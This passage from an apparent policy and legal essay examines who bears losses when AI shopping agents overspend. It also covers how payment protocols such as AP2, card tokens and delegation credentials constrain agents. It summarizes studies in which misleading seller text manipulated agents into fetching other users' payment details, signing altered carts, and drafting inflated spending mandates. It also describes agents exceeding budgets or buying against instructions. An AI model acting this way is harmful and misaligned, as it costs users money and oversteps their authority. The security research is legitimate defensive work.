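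The case for leaving the loss with users is that they choose the agent, write its instructions and decide how much money it can reach. Kiplinger suggests giving the agent a separate checking account with a small balance, which would have prevented the $900 purchase at almost no cost. Guaranteed refunds, like voiding orders, would give users less reason to do this and would invite false claims. But a user who gave the agent a clear $100 limit has already done what most people would consider sensible, and making that user pay when the agent ignores the limit will not improve the software.

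Banks can spread losses across millions of customers and are good at spotting stolen cards, but they are less prepared to deal with an agent exceeding its instructions. Speakers at a June conference warned that banks' fraud and identity checks were not designed for software that acts as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*). An order from the consumer's usual agent, on the consumer's card, from a reputable shop, looks normal to a bank that doesn't know about the $100 limit.

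Liability would also cost banks a lot compared with what they earn from small payments. Suppose, for illustration, that agents overspend in this way once in every 500 purchases and the bank absorbs $850 each time. The expected loss is $1.70 per purchase. A large bank usually earns well under a dollar in fees on a $100 debit purchase, so it would refuse agents' payments or charge extra for them. Either response might be reasonable, but it would affect careful users too.

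Shops could prevent some losses by asking for confirmation of unusually large orders or by offering easy returns. A shop that takes back an unopened machine loses much less than $900, so a right to return it would often be cheaper for everyone than a dispute over authority. However, National Law Review's *Agentic AI Commerce* (2026) observes that retailers can control the risks of their own agents but not those of outside ones. If shops had to refund every purchase above a budget they never saw, many would block outside agents.

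The best argument for the New York attorney's position is that the AI provider is the only one of these parties that can fix the agent for everybody. Covering the losses in the illustration above would add a dollar or two per purchase to the agent's price. As with a supplier's warranty to sellers, the main objection is that the provider may have to pay for a user's badly worded instruction. It is easy to judge whether an agent stayed within a $100 budget, but not whether it followed a request for "a really good coffee machine, not too expensive".

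Congress may eventually give users a more direct claim against providers. A draft bill that Senator Warner's office summarized in *The Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act* (2026) would let people appoint software agents that must act in their best interests online, and would require large platforms to give those agents access. That duty might support a claim for the extra $800. The consumer would still have to sue or complain to a regulator, whereas a bank refund can arrive within days.

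Dividing losses among the provider, the bank and the consumer seems better than putting every loss on one party. The provider could bear the loss when its agent breaks a limit in a signed mandate. The bank could refund the consumer first and then recover the money from the provider, as EU banks already can from payment initiation services. If the consumer had given the same $100 limit to the bank, and the bank let a $900 payment through, the bank should bear the loss. The consumer would remain responsible for vague instructions and for approving purchases without reading them. This would give all three a reason to record limits in a form that a payment system can check before making a payment.

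## Payment credentials that refuse out-of-scope purchases

The firm whose agent ordered $40,000 of servers could have avoided most of the argument about refunds by giving the agent a more restricted means of payment. If the agent had no company card, only a digital credential that could pay three named sellers up to $2,000 at a time, its payment to a seller not on that list would have failed, and the firm would still have its money.

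Businesses have given employees cards with spending limits for years. Payment companies are now building more detailed versions for AI agents that let several companies automatically check what the user allowed. The most thoroughly documented is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Google announced it in September 2025, released version 0.2 in April 2026, and has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes authentication standards.

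### One purchase under AP2

Suppose the firm wants its agent to buy $1,800 of memory modules from an approved seller unsupervised. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the agent first drafts two mandates, called "open" because they are not yet tied to a particular cart. The open Checkout Mandate lists the permitted items and the three permitted sellers. The open Payment Mandate restricts the payment, for example to a maximum of $2,000 and to those same sellers.

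A manager reviews both on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code, not AI, such as a phone's wallet app. Once the manager approves, perhaps with a fingerprint, the software signs the mandates with either the manager's own digital credential or a key belonging to the company that provides the agent. If it uses the company's key, sellers have to trust that company to have shown the manager the right text. Each open mandate also names the agent's public key, so other software can't use a copied mandate.

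The agent then fills a cart, and the seller signs a record of its contents. Next, the agent signs two "closed" mandates. The closed Checkout Mandate accepts that cart, and the closed Payment Mandate states the payee, amount and card. Both contain a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the seller's signed record. Changing one item or one cent of the price would change the hash, so nobody can use the payment approval for another cart.

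Next, the agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, typically a digital wallet. The provider verifies the signatures, checks the payment against every limit, and issues a token that stands in for the card number and works only for this purchase. The agent takes the token and the Checkout Mandates to the seller. The seller checks that the cart is the one it signed and satisfies the limits on sellers and items. Finally, the seller's payment processor checks that the token covers this checkout and charges the card. The seller and the processor each return a signed receipt.

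AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code to perform all these checks, even at a company that uses AI for everything else. An agent can't use persuasion to change the result of comparing 180,000 cents with 200,000 cents. If the manager is available, the process is shorter because the manager sees the finished cart and approves the closed mandates directly.

### The same checks on the $40,000 order

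Now the agent fills a cart with $40,000 of servers from the fourth seller. Nothing stops it, and the seller can sign the cart. But when the agent asks for a token, the credential provider finds that the amount is too high and that the seller isn't an approved payee, so it must refuse and return a receipt containing an error. If the agent goes to the seller anyway, the seller finds that it isn't on the list of allowed merchants and must refuse to complete the checkout.

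Under AP2, a purchase attempt ends if the mandate doesn't approve it. If the checker can't tell whether a purchase meets a limit, it can bring the user back to approve the cart in person. If software doesn't recognize a limit, it must treat that limit as violated and refuse the payment.

A seller may also reply that it doesn't accept mandates, in which case AP2 lets the agent use an ordinary checkout. If the agent also has access to a company card saved in a browser, it can buy the servers with that card. The capped credential therefore protects the firm only if the agent has no other way to pay.

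A contract may exist even if payment is refused, depending on who refuses and when. Under AP2, a seller signs a cart to show that it will fulfil the order, so a court might treat the signed cart as an offer and the closed Checkout Mandate as the firm's acceptance. If the credential provider refuses payment, it normally does so before the seller has received that mandate, so there is probably no contract. The answer is less certain if the seller accepts the mandate and the processor then declines the card, because the seller holds signed evidence that the agent agreed to buy. A seller could remove the doubt by stating in its terms that no contract exists until it issues a successful receipt.

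AP2 also divides the limits between the companies that check them. Limits on sellers and items are in the Checkout Mandate, which goes to the seller. The $2,000 maximum is in the Payment Mandate, which goes to the credential provider, the processor and sometimes the card network. Hiding the maximum from the seller makes sense, since a seller that knew the firm would pay up to $2,000 might charge that much. But a seller that never sees a limit can still argue that the agent had apparent authority to exceed it. The list of allowed sellers gives the firm more legal protection than the maximum does, because the fourth seller has to read it.

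### Limits that software can check

AP2's standard limits compare one recorded value with another, which works well for amounts and names but much less well for people's reasons for buying things.

| What the user wants | Can software check it? |
|---|---|
| At most $2,000 per payment | Yes |
| At most $10,000 in total | Yes, if somebody keeps a running total |
| Only three named sellers | Yes |
| One pair of shoes, in either of two listed styles | Yes, from the item numbers |
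| At most 12 payments, a month apart | Yes |
| A fair price | Only against a reference price that somebody supplies |
| Flights for the right weekend | Only if the user gives dates and the airline reports them in a standard form |
| A gift that a friend will like | No |

A user can often replace a vague wish with a precise limit, such as a list of item numbers. This suits a firm that needs a particular memory module, but a shopping agent is much less useful to someone who can already name the exact product. Users who can't name it have to leave the agent more room to choose badly.

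Wagman, who gave the example of holiday flights for the wrong weekend, wants mandates to record users' priorities and when the agent must ask first, such as before any nonrefundable purchase. AP2 could support this, because anyone can define a new kind of limit by specifying its format and how to evaluate it. A rule against nonrefundable tickets would work if airlines labelled their tickets consistently. At first, though, most sellers' software would not recognize the new limit, and those sellers would have to reject every mandate that contained it.

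Even a precise limit can be misapplied if its unit is unclear. AP2 defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but its example gives the figure as 100.50. AP2 doesn't state a unit for the total budget. If a firm enters 10000 to set a budget of $100, its wallet could treat this as $10,000.

### Tokens from the card networks

Visa and Mastercard announced payment systems for AI agents in April 2025. Each gives the agent a token instead of the real card number, and the network can tie that token to a particular agent. The cardholder sets spending limits through a bank's or an agent's app. The network or the bank that issued the card can decline a seller's request to charge the token.

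Sellers need to change relatively little, because they receive something close to an ordinary card payment. The network sees every charge to the token, at any shop, so it is well placed to keep a running total. But a standard card authorization includes the seller and the amount and usually not the items, so the network can stop a $40,000 payment but usually can't tell $1,800 of memory modules from $1,800 of game consoles.

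In AP2, the credential provider can pass the Payment Mandate to the card network and receive one of these tokens, restricted to that purchase. Mastercard also has Verifiable Intent, which produces proof of what the user authorized. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, classify it as a tool for settling disputes afterwards, not for preventing payments.

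### Tokens for a single merchant

OpenAI and Stripe developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which gives a seller a token for one checkout. In the protocol's *Delegate payment*, the request for a token states a maximum amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and expiry time, and marks the token as single-use. Adyen, a payment company that supports the protocol, defines the maximum amount as the most that anyone can charge to the payment method.

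The AI company usually sets these limits, and they need not match the user's budget. Worldpay, another payment company, describes the token's value and expiry as "specified by OpenAI", and Checkout.com's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* documentation requires the party requesting the token to supply the spending limits. If a consumer sets a $100 budget and the agent puts a $900 coffee machine in the cart, the AI company can still request a $900 token. That token prevents the seller from charging $950 or charging twice, and prevents a thief from spending it at another shop, but it doesn't hold the agent to the $100 budget.

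The AI company could compare the cart with the budget before it requests the token, or ask the user. OpenAI shelved its in-chat checkout earlier in 2026, according to Wagman, and for now its newer ChatGPT Wallet avoids the problem by requiring a person to approve every purchase. A single-merchant token mainly protects the user from the seller, so the company that runs the agent has to protect the user from the agent. That company may also be the one whose model made the mistake.

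### Programmable wallets

A programmable wallet is an account on a public blockchain whose code determines which transfers are valid. A firm might let its agent's key send up to 2,000 digital dollars a day to three listed addresses. If the agent tries to send 40,000, the code rejects the transfer and no money moves. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, has published such code. The wallet's owner signs a permission that specifies the spender, token, allowance and period.

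The main advantage is that the limit holds without the cooperation of any bank or AI company. It also holds even if someone has completely deceived the agent. But the code can check only addresses and amounts, and a payment within the limit is normally final, with no chargeback. Anyone who holds the owner's key can also change the rules, so the firm shouldn't keep that key anywhere the agent can reach.

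| System | Who sets the limit | Who enforces it | What the seller sees | Contract after a refused payment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 mandates | User, on a screen without AI | Credential provider and processor; the seller for sellers and items | Limits on sellers and items, but normally not the price limit | Probably not, if the credential provider refuses first |
| Card-network agent token | Cardholder | Card network or issuing bank | An approved or declined card | Depends on the seller's terms |
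| Single-merchant token | AI company | Payment company that handles the token | A token for its own checkout | Depends on the seller's terms |
| Programmable wallet | Wallet's owner | Code on the blockchain | Whether the money arrived | Possibly, if the agent agreed to buy before paying |

The last column matters most for expensive orders. When a grocer's website declines a card, both sides usually treat the order as canceled. A server vendor may accept a purchase order first and bill later, and a failed payment then looks like a default by the buyer.

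### Orders on credit

None of these systems controls what an agent promises. Suppose the firm has an account with a seller that sends an invoice after 30 days. The agent emails a purchase order for $40,000 of servers, and the seller ships them. The payment credential doesn't block the order because the agent hasn't tried to pay. If the firm has paid the seller's invoices for similar amounts over the past year, agency law probably makes it pay this one too.

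A deposit could similarly get a large order past the limit. An approved seller might accept $2,000 now and $38,000 on delivery. The $2,000 payment is within the maximum, and AP2's standard checkout limits cover sellers and items but not the total price. Unless the firm had also listed the permitted items, both mandates could pass. The seller would then have a signed acceptance and a cleared payment, which is better evidence of a contract than it would have had without AP2.

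A firm can close most of this gap by telling its sellers in writing that the agent may buy only by paying immediately with the capped credential. This notice rules out apparent authority to buy on credit.

### Many small payments

A maximum per payment also does little against an agent that pays repeatedly. Twenty payments of $2,000 total $40,000, and each one is within the limit.

AP2 deals with this in two ways. An open Payment Mandate ordinarily covers one purchase, and the user has to add a recurrence limit before the agent can reuse it. The user can also set a budget for all the payments together. If *m* is the maximum per payment, *n* the number of payments allowed and *B* the budget, the most an agent can spend under one mandate is

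min(*n* × *m*, *B*).

If a credential allows 20 payments of up to $2,000 each within a total budget of $10,000, the agent can make five full payments before the credential provider refuses the sixth. Without the budget, the agent could spend $40,000.

The formula depends on an accurate count of spending. If the firm has spent $8,000 of its $10,000 and two requests for $2,000 each arrive together, a wallet that checks both before recording either will approve both, for a total of $12,000. In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) look for 18 security properties in such systems, including keeping to a budget during simultaneous payments.

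AP2's protection against reuse is also limited. It forbids the agent to reuse a one-purchase mandate unless a checker rejected the previous attempt, but it only permits credential providers, networks and processors to reject duplicates, without requiring them to. It is odd to put the stricter rule on the agent, since AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker. The documentation sensibly suggests letting ordinary code control the agent's signing key.

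Budgets also apply separately to each mandate. A manager who approves four mandates with budgets of $10,000 each has authorized $40,000. A wallet allowance that renews daily adds up in the same way, since $2,000 a day is $60,000 over 30 days. Users who want to cap their total losses need a total limit on the account as well as a limit on each task.

### How the protocols performed in security tests

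Early research focused on AP2's first version. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) identified ways to reuse a valid mandate or redirect it to a different purchase. Version 0.2 addresses some of these problems by tying each closed mandate to one cart and one open mandate. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) found a problem that signatures can't solve, because they protect a mandate but not the reasoning that led the agent to create it. That study was small and had no comparison with normal shopping. Louck and colleagues count ten attempts in it, all at a single shopping task.

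Louck and colleagues then ran a much larger test of version 0.2, using Google's unmodified sample software and 1,544 scenarios. They put misleading text in sellers' product listings. In 90% of 50 trials, the text led the agent to look up another user's payment details. In 56% of 50 trials, it produced a validly signed cart that didn't match what the seller had displayed. In 73.3% of 90 trials, a false claim about the products led the agent to recommend a more expensive one.

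Those figures are closer to a worst case than an average. The researchers rewrote the text between rounds to make it more effective, and the rate for payment details rose from 32% to 60% and then 90%. They also got all three headline rates on small, cheap Gemini models, though Google's samples use these models or are moving to them. Across 17 Google models, the false claim worked between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time, and more capable models weren't reliably safer. It worked 41.1% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but only 1.2% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, so models can learn to check such claims.

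In a separate test, which produced the most useful result for a firm choosing its limits, Louck and colleagues ran AP2's own payee and amount checks on successful manipulations from 27 models.

| What the manipulation changed | Number | Result of AP2's checks |
|---|---|---|
| Who received the money | 634 | A list of payees stopped all of them |
| The price, from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A maximum at the original price stopped all of them |
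| The product, to a more expensive one | 567 | A tight maximum stopped all of them, but a generous one let them through |
| Extra items at the same total price | 597 | The maximum stopped none of them |

The limits worked very well against changes they could measure. The test didn't include AP2's limit on items, which ought to reject the extra items as well. But Google's sample agent for purchases with a person present leaves the limits empty, and AP2's software treats an empty list as having no violations. A developer who copies that sample and removes the human approval would end up with signed mandates that restrict almost nothing.

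No limit would have prevented the agent from looking up someone else's payment details, because the lookup happens before any mandate exists. Louck and colleagues propose that the wallet identify the user from the login session, so the agent can't name another account.

Louck and colleagues also propose that the agent ask for confirmation whenever it picks a product that costs more than the cheapest suitable one. This rule flagged all 68 manipulated carts they tried it on. It also interrupted 16 of 24 legitimate requests for premium products, and none of those 16 stated a budget. They conclude that stating a budget lets users avoid the interruptions without losing protection. That seems too optimistic, because a seller can then steer the agent to anything that costs less than the budget.

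The agent drafts the mandates, so an attacker can also corrupt the limits before the user signs them. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Beyond the Mandate*, using their own test system because no complete public AP2 deployment was available. A user asks for a camera costing at most $50. A dishonest seller gives the agent information that leads it to draft a mandate with an $80 maximum and no restriction on payees, and to explain the extra $30 as room for checkout costs. The approval screen displays the mandate accurately, and the user accepts it. The seller then charges $80 for the same camera, and the purchase passes every check.

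This demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed. It belongs to a catalogue of 48 threats, of which Aviv and colleagues rated eight as high in at least one type of deployment. The ratings depend partly on judgement, and one of the eight, poisoning an agent's information before signing, scored 7.2, just above the threshold of 7 for "high". For the camera case, they propose that the approval screen should reject any maximum above the user's own figure and clearly warn when payees are unrestricted.

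Jiang and colleagues analyzed the payment protocols themselves instead of testing AI models. They wrote mathematical models of AP2, the Agentic Commerce Protocol and two systems for paying over web connections, x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol. They checked these with Tamarin, a program that either proves that a property holds in every possible run of a model or finds a run that breaks it. Of their 86 cases, 46 reproduced known problems or ones used for calibration, and 40 revealed new problems. They confirmed ten representative findings with working code or other concrete demonstrations. The rest are inconsistencies in the specifications, and a careful developer may already have avoided some of them.

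An x402 server may deliver a service as soon as a blockchain has received a payment, without waiting for confirmation. If the network later drops the payment, the seller has delivered the service without being paid. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) found a related flaw by sending copies of one signed payment at the same time, up to 50 in local tests. The digital token moved only once, but a server that kept no record of used payments delivered the service for every copy.

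Sellers bear the losses in both of these x402 cases. The user's spending limit worked, since the user paid no more than once. In these studies, the greater danger to users comes from limits that are missing, too loose or wrong when the user signs them.

### Records without a rule for losses

Critics of AP2 complain that it provides proof of what happened but no rule for who pays for it. Wagman points out that a signature can't show whether an agent understood its user, and doubts that the companies writing these protocols will agree on how to divide losses, since each would prefer somebody else to pay.

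Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the AI company has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. Each record may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task.

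According to the article's headline, Google's system is no help when an agent buys something its user didn't approve. That seems too harsh. An AP2 seller can't complete a checkout without a suitable mandate, and a user who only wanted a search would have had no reason to sign one. The purchase should therefore fail, unless the agent could use a saved card or an older mandate that was still valid. The criticism is stronger for purchases within a mandate's limits, because the standard fields don't include the user's original request. In the camera example, they would show the user's signed approval for $80 but not the request to spend no more than $50.

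AP2 is intended to provide "supporting evidence that helps payment networks establish accountability and liability principles". It isn't presented as a solution to the problem of liability, and the specification doesn't cover how disputes are resolved. This division of work is reasonable because a technical standard can't override consumer law, whereas a card network can write rules that bind its banks and sellers.

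When the card industry introduced chips, the networks similarly made whichever party hadn't adopted the technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. A rule for agents could make a credential provider pay if it issued a token for $40,000 under a $2,000 mandate, and make a seller pay if it completed an order without checking the Checkout Mandate. Signed mandates make both failures fairly easy to prove, which is an advantage over a settings file that the user controls.

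The evidence is still harder to assemble than it should be, because the Payment Mandate doesn't list what the agent bought. To find out, a bank has to get the Checkout Mandate from the seller or the agent's provider, either of which may be the party at fault. AP2 acknowledges that automatic retrieval would be useful but leaves it for later, along with rules on how long anyone must keep the records.

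## Proving an agent's identity and the limits of its authority

Besides restricting an agent's payment credential, a firm can give the agent a signed digital credential that states the limits of the agent's authority. The payment restriction doesn't stop the agent from ordering $40,000 of servers on credit. But a seller that reads "$2,000 an order, three named sellers only" in the signed credential can't reasonably believe that the agent may spend $40,000, so the agent has no apparent authority to place the order.

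The answer is less certain if the seller could have read the limits but didn't. The usual reason for not making sellers investigate is that it would slow trade, but that reason is much weaker if the seller's software can check a credential automatically for less than a cent. In the earlier illustration, where one order in 500 is out of scope, even a grocer with $30 at risk would gain from a check that cost 5 cents. A seller that skips the check will struggle to show that its belief in the agent's authority was reasonable, although no court appears to have decided the point for AI agents.

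A credential that states the agent's limits is fairer to the seller than constructive notice of a company's memorandum was to the coke supplier, because the limits arrive with the order and software can apply them without a lawyer. A seller that had to find the limits in a registry it had never heard of would be in the same position as the coke supplier.

Until such checks are common, a seller without the software to run them isn't being unreasonable. In the meantime, the firm can write to its suppliers that the agent has only the authority stated in its current credential, which puts them on notice whether or not they check it.

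A credential can also increase the firm's liability. If an employee enters the agent's spending limit as $20,000 instead of $2,000, the seller sees a statement signed by the firm that its agent may spend $20,000, and a court would probably hold the firm to it.

### How a user delegates authority

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to issue such credentials using two systems that most websites already support. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give one online service limited access to another, such as letting a calendar app read an airline itinerary. OpenID Connect adds proof of who the person is, which an identity provider such as Google supplies. For the firm's purchasing agent, the process would work roughly like this:

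1. A manager logs in to the identity provider, which issues a signed token saying who the manager is.
2. The manager registers the agent with the provider. A second token identifies this particular agent and can describe its abilities and known limitations. The company that supplies the agent could do this step automatically.
3. The manager signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two. It states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether the manager has withdrawn it.
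4. The agent presents the tokens to the seller with its order.
5. The seller's software checks the signatures, the expiry time, any withdrawal and the limits, and rejects the order if a check fails.

The seller also has to know that the sender is the agent named in the token. The seller can send a random number for the agent to sign with a private key, so that somebody who has copied only the token can't use it. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a related proposal, recommends such keys and advises against passwords shared between the agent and the service, because automated systems are more likely to leak them.

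These steps prove that the manager gave the agent permission, but not that the manager was entitled to give it. A junior employee with a company login could sign a token for $1 million. Blycha and colleagues point out that current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorization, but not whether anyone validly granted the legal authority behind it. A careful seller would want the firm itself, not just one employee, to vouch for large limits.

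*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates identity binding from certification. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company, as a licence plate links a car to its driver. Certification supports claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use or whether anyone reviews its actions. An agent ID holds this information and is attached to an "instance", one running copy of an agent with its own user, memory and tools. This matters because two copies of the same model may work for different firms under different limits.

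Chan and colleagues also explain why better training can't replace this infrastructure. Training can make an agent less likely to order the servers, but it can't assure the seller that somebody will answer for the order. They compare training to driving lessons and infrastructure to traffic lights. Identity binding could also give the seller evidence that the agent had made the contract on a particular firm's behalf, in case the firm later denied it.

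### Why authority can shrink but not grow

An agent can pass part of its work to a second agent, called a sub-agent. Suppose the firm's purchasing agent may spend up to $2,000 an order at sellers A, B and C until 6 p.m. It gives a sub-agent a credential to spend up to $500 at seller A until 3 p.m. The sub-agent then gives a third agent a credential to spend up to $5,000 at sellers A and D until midnight.

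The seller can't accept that last credential without checking it, because the sub-agent had no $5,000 permission to give. If agents could widen their authority by delegating it, the purchasing agent could get around the firm's $2,000 limit by creating a sub-agent with a $50,000 limit and buying the servers through it.

To prevent this, *OpenID Connect for Agents* requires the system to validate the whole chain and to ensure that nobody passes on more permission than they hold. The seller starts with the firm's signature and checks that each credential names the key that signed the next one. With spending limits *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ along the chain, the most that the last agent can spend on an order is

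min(*c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ).

The permitted sellers are those that appear in every credential, and the earliest expiry time applies. The third agent could therefore spend at most $500 at seller A until 3 p.m. Rejecting its credential would be safer, since an attempt to widen a limit suggests that something has gone wrong higher up the chain of delegation.

The firm should also decide whether the agent may delegate. A human agent generally needs the principal's consent to appoint a subagent, because the principal chose that agent for their judgment. Blycha and colleagues think this rule doesn't govern AI agents, because they aren't agents in law. But they think its rationale may apply more strongly to software that can create subagents faster than anyone could review them. A credential can forbid delegation or limit how many levels of it are allowed.

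As with separate payment mandates, limiting spending under each credential doesn't limit the total. If the purchasing agent has a budget of $10,000 and gives ten sub-agents $10,000 each, no sub-agent has a larger budget than the purchasing agent, but together they can spend $100,000. The firm needs either one running total for all of them or a rule that the sub-agents' budgets add up to no more than $10,000.

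Limits are also harder to pass on when agents communicate in ordinary language. South and colleagues describe a project management agent that asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent replies with its exact interpretation of the permission, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset. Either the user or the first agent approves this interpretation, and the system logs it. Approval by the user is much better, because if the first agent misunderstood the user's instructions, it may approve an equally mistaken interpretation.

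### What the existing standards cover

OAuth, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, and OpenID Connect, published by the OpenID Foundation, were in wide use before AI agents began shopping, and they fit agents imperfectly. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey from April, OAuth 2.0 assumes that a person is present to give consent and that permission passes only once, from one program to one service.

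A developer who uses OAuth unchanged tends to end up with one of two bad arrangements. The agent either reuses the user's own token, so the seller can't tell the agent from the user, or holds a permanent key with very broad permissions. *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that lets every service in a longer chain trace an agent's authority back to the original person.

Companies can already manage agents inside their own organizations with products such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID. Dealing with strangers is harder, because the fourth seller has to decide which identity providers to trust, and its software has to interpret "computer parts" the way the firm does. Payment mandates solve some of these problems for individual purchases, but not for a purchase order on credit.

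### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

Blycha and colleagues published a much more ambitious design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in November 2026. It is meant to connect an agent's technical permissions to the person or company legally responsible for the agent.

Under AULA, each AI system has an entry in a registry that ties it to an identified person or company. Contracts written in both ordinary language and code set out its authority. Before the agent acts, a program called a legal interlock compares the proposed act with those contracts. It can allow the act, deny it, refer it to a responsible person, or forward it to a central system that has information the interlock lacks. If the firm's contracts required human approval for orders above $2,000, a manager would see the exact $40,000 order. Approving it would let the interlock carry out only that order.

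The seller runs its own interlock and doesn't have to trust the firm's. The agent shows the seller a credential and references to the contracts behind the credential. The seller checks these against signed registry records, which it may have stored earlier. The public can search the registry for an AI system but not for its owner's name. The registrar holds the name and discloses it when local law provides for this.

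AULA also lets a firm train a machine learning component on its managers' past decisions. The component can tighten the agent's limits or require another approval, but it can't loosen the limits. This is a sensible precaution, since an error by the component can't authorize the servers. An error can still do damage, because blocking a valid order may put the firm in breach of its contract with a supplier.

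Blycha and colleagues argue that layers of protection make unlawful acts much less likely, provided the layers fail independently. If three independent checks each miss 10% of bad orders, only one bad order in 1,000 will get past all three. But if an employee has entered a limit of $50,000 instead of $2,000, every check that relies on that limit will pass a $40,000 order. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that shared failures weaken their argument, and they plan simulations to measure the effect.

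AULA is a design that has not been tested empirically, and empirical validation is on its list of open questions. It leaves the exact format of its messages to later standards work and the detailed mechanics of limiting delegated permissions to another paper. The protocols for registering agents and checking their authority are meant to be open, but implementations may contain protected components. A footnote cites provisional patent applications in Australia and the United States, by a company called LexChip, for enforcing legal limits on a device. A firm adopting AULA would need to find out which parts required a licence.

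### An order six minutes after revocation

Suppose the firm discovers at noon that its agent is misbehaving and revokes its authority at once. An approved seller has a cached copy of the agent's credential, valid until 12:10. At 12:06 the agent orders $1,800 of memory modules. The seller's software finds a genuine signature, an unexpired credential and an order within the limits, so the seller ships.

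The firm probably has to pay. The agent's actual authority ended at noon, but its apparent authority lasts as long as the seller can reasonably believe the agent is authorized, and this seller made the check the system required. The firm probably would not have to pay if the seller had reason to doubt the agent's authority.

| Situation | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| $1,800 order at 12:06; the seller has heard nothing | Firm |
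| Same order, but the seller received the revocation at 12:04 | Seller |
| Same order, but it arrives at 12:11 | Seller |
| $40,000 order at 12:06, when the credential shows a $2,000 limit | Seller |
| $1,800 order at 12:06; the seller had agreed to check for revocation online but used its cached copy | Seller |

If a court treats the agent as the firm's tool, the seller has a better argument in every row, because a tool has no authority for the firm to withdraw. The firm could still rely on any agreement about checking, and on the credential as evidence that the seller knew the order was a mistake.

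An order is usually only an offer, so the credential may expire before the seller accepts. If the seller receives the order at 12:06 but accepts it at 12:30, after the credential has expired, a careful seller would check the credential again. The two firms could avoid a dispute over timing by agreeing on when the seller must check, such as when it confirms the order.

The firm can reduce its risk by using credentials that expire sooner. If the firm revokes a credential at a random moment, on average half its lifetime remains, so an agent with a ten-minute credential could keep buying for an average of five minutes. At one $2,000 order a minute, it could spend about $10,000 on average, or about $20,000 in the worst case. One-minute credentials would cut those amounts by 90%, but each agent would need 1,440 new credentials a day instead of 144. If the service that issues them failed for five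 minutes, every agent would have to stop buying.

Checking every order online would nearly close the gap, but sellers would depend on a service that might be down, and whoever runs it would see every purchase. It seems better to use cached credentials for small orders and require an online check for large ones, since a seller with $38,000 at risk can wait a few seconds.

AULA uses short-lived credentials and sends any revocation to sellers' interlocks at once. A seller that the message doesn't reach must stop relying on the credential when it expires. Revoking one credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, so the firm doesn't have to track down each sub-agent. If stopping the agent altogether would be too disruptive, the firm can narrow the agent's limits instead.

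The system also records when the firm revoked the authority and when each seller's interlock received the revocation, which would settle much of the dispute over the 12:06 order. Contracts can make a recorded revocation count as notice to the seller and divide losses from orders placed in the gap between those two times. Whether a registry entry gives notice to anyone else depends on legislation. Contracts under AULA can also require a notice period before revocation takes effect, which could lengthen the gap, so a firm would need an exception for emergencies.

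### Where proof of authority fails

Even a secure credential is of little use if its terms are vague. If a firm signs a credential that lets its agent buy "computer parts," a seller could cite that wording to argue that the firm authorized an order for servers. South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources, such as accounts, files and websites, from limits on tasks. Ordinary software can enforce resource limits fairly reliably, but task limits often need interpretation.

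They suggest that an AI model translate the user's wishes into exact rules for the user to approve. In their example, a user allows access to folders about a project but not to financial folders, and the model produces a rule that blocks a folder called "financials2023". The user might not notice that the rule fails to block a financial folder created next year. Such errors are harder to spot in long lists of rules, and people who are frequently asked for approval learn to give it without reading. An attacker could also manipulate the translation, much as the dishonest seller did in the camera example.

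Even if the terms of an agent's authority are clear, a thief who has the agent's private key can sign orders that pass every check. *AI Identity* describes a defence in which a secure vault keeps the real credential and gives the agent only a reference to it. Someone who steals the agent's data then gets nothing usable, and the firm can cancel the reference. But the vault doesn't help if an attacker tricks the agent into making the request itself.

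Software is also easy to copy. A seller can't distinguish the original agent from a copy that has its private key, though a copy without the key can't prove that it is the original. Blycha and colleagues propose keeping keys in hardware from which nobody can extract them, and having sellers refuse any copy that lacks its own registration. They concede that somebody could still run a copy of an openly available model on other hardware. These measures only limit what the copy can buy from sellers that check.

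The reverse problem is an owner discarding an agent's identity to escape its bad record. Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web*, compare this to using shell companies. The agent might keep its money and abilities but take a new name that doesn't carry the old one's liabilities. They propose "soulbound" credentials, which an owner can't transfer to another agent. These would stop owners from selling an agent's good reputation, but wouldn't by themselves stop them from starting over under a new identity. To prevent that, sellers would have to distrust newcomers or know which person or company owned each agent.

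An identity provider that handles all of an agent's logins can threaten privacy by building a detailed record of the user's life. South and colleagues consider verifiable credentials, a standard format from the World Wide Web Consortium, better for privacy because a user can disclose only the facts a particular seller needs. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold users' names and reveal them when there is good reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. They don't settle who should be able to request the names, and they warn that less anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers.

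Price limits are private too, and AP2 normally hides a firm's maximum from the seller. But hiding it loses the firm some protection against apparent authority. An intermediary could solve this by confirming to the seller that a particular order is within the limit, without revealing how much more the firm would pay. This would work only if the seller couldn't find the maximum by submitting one price after another.

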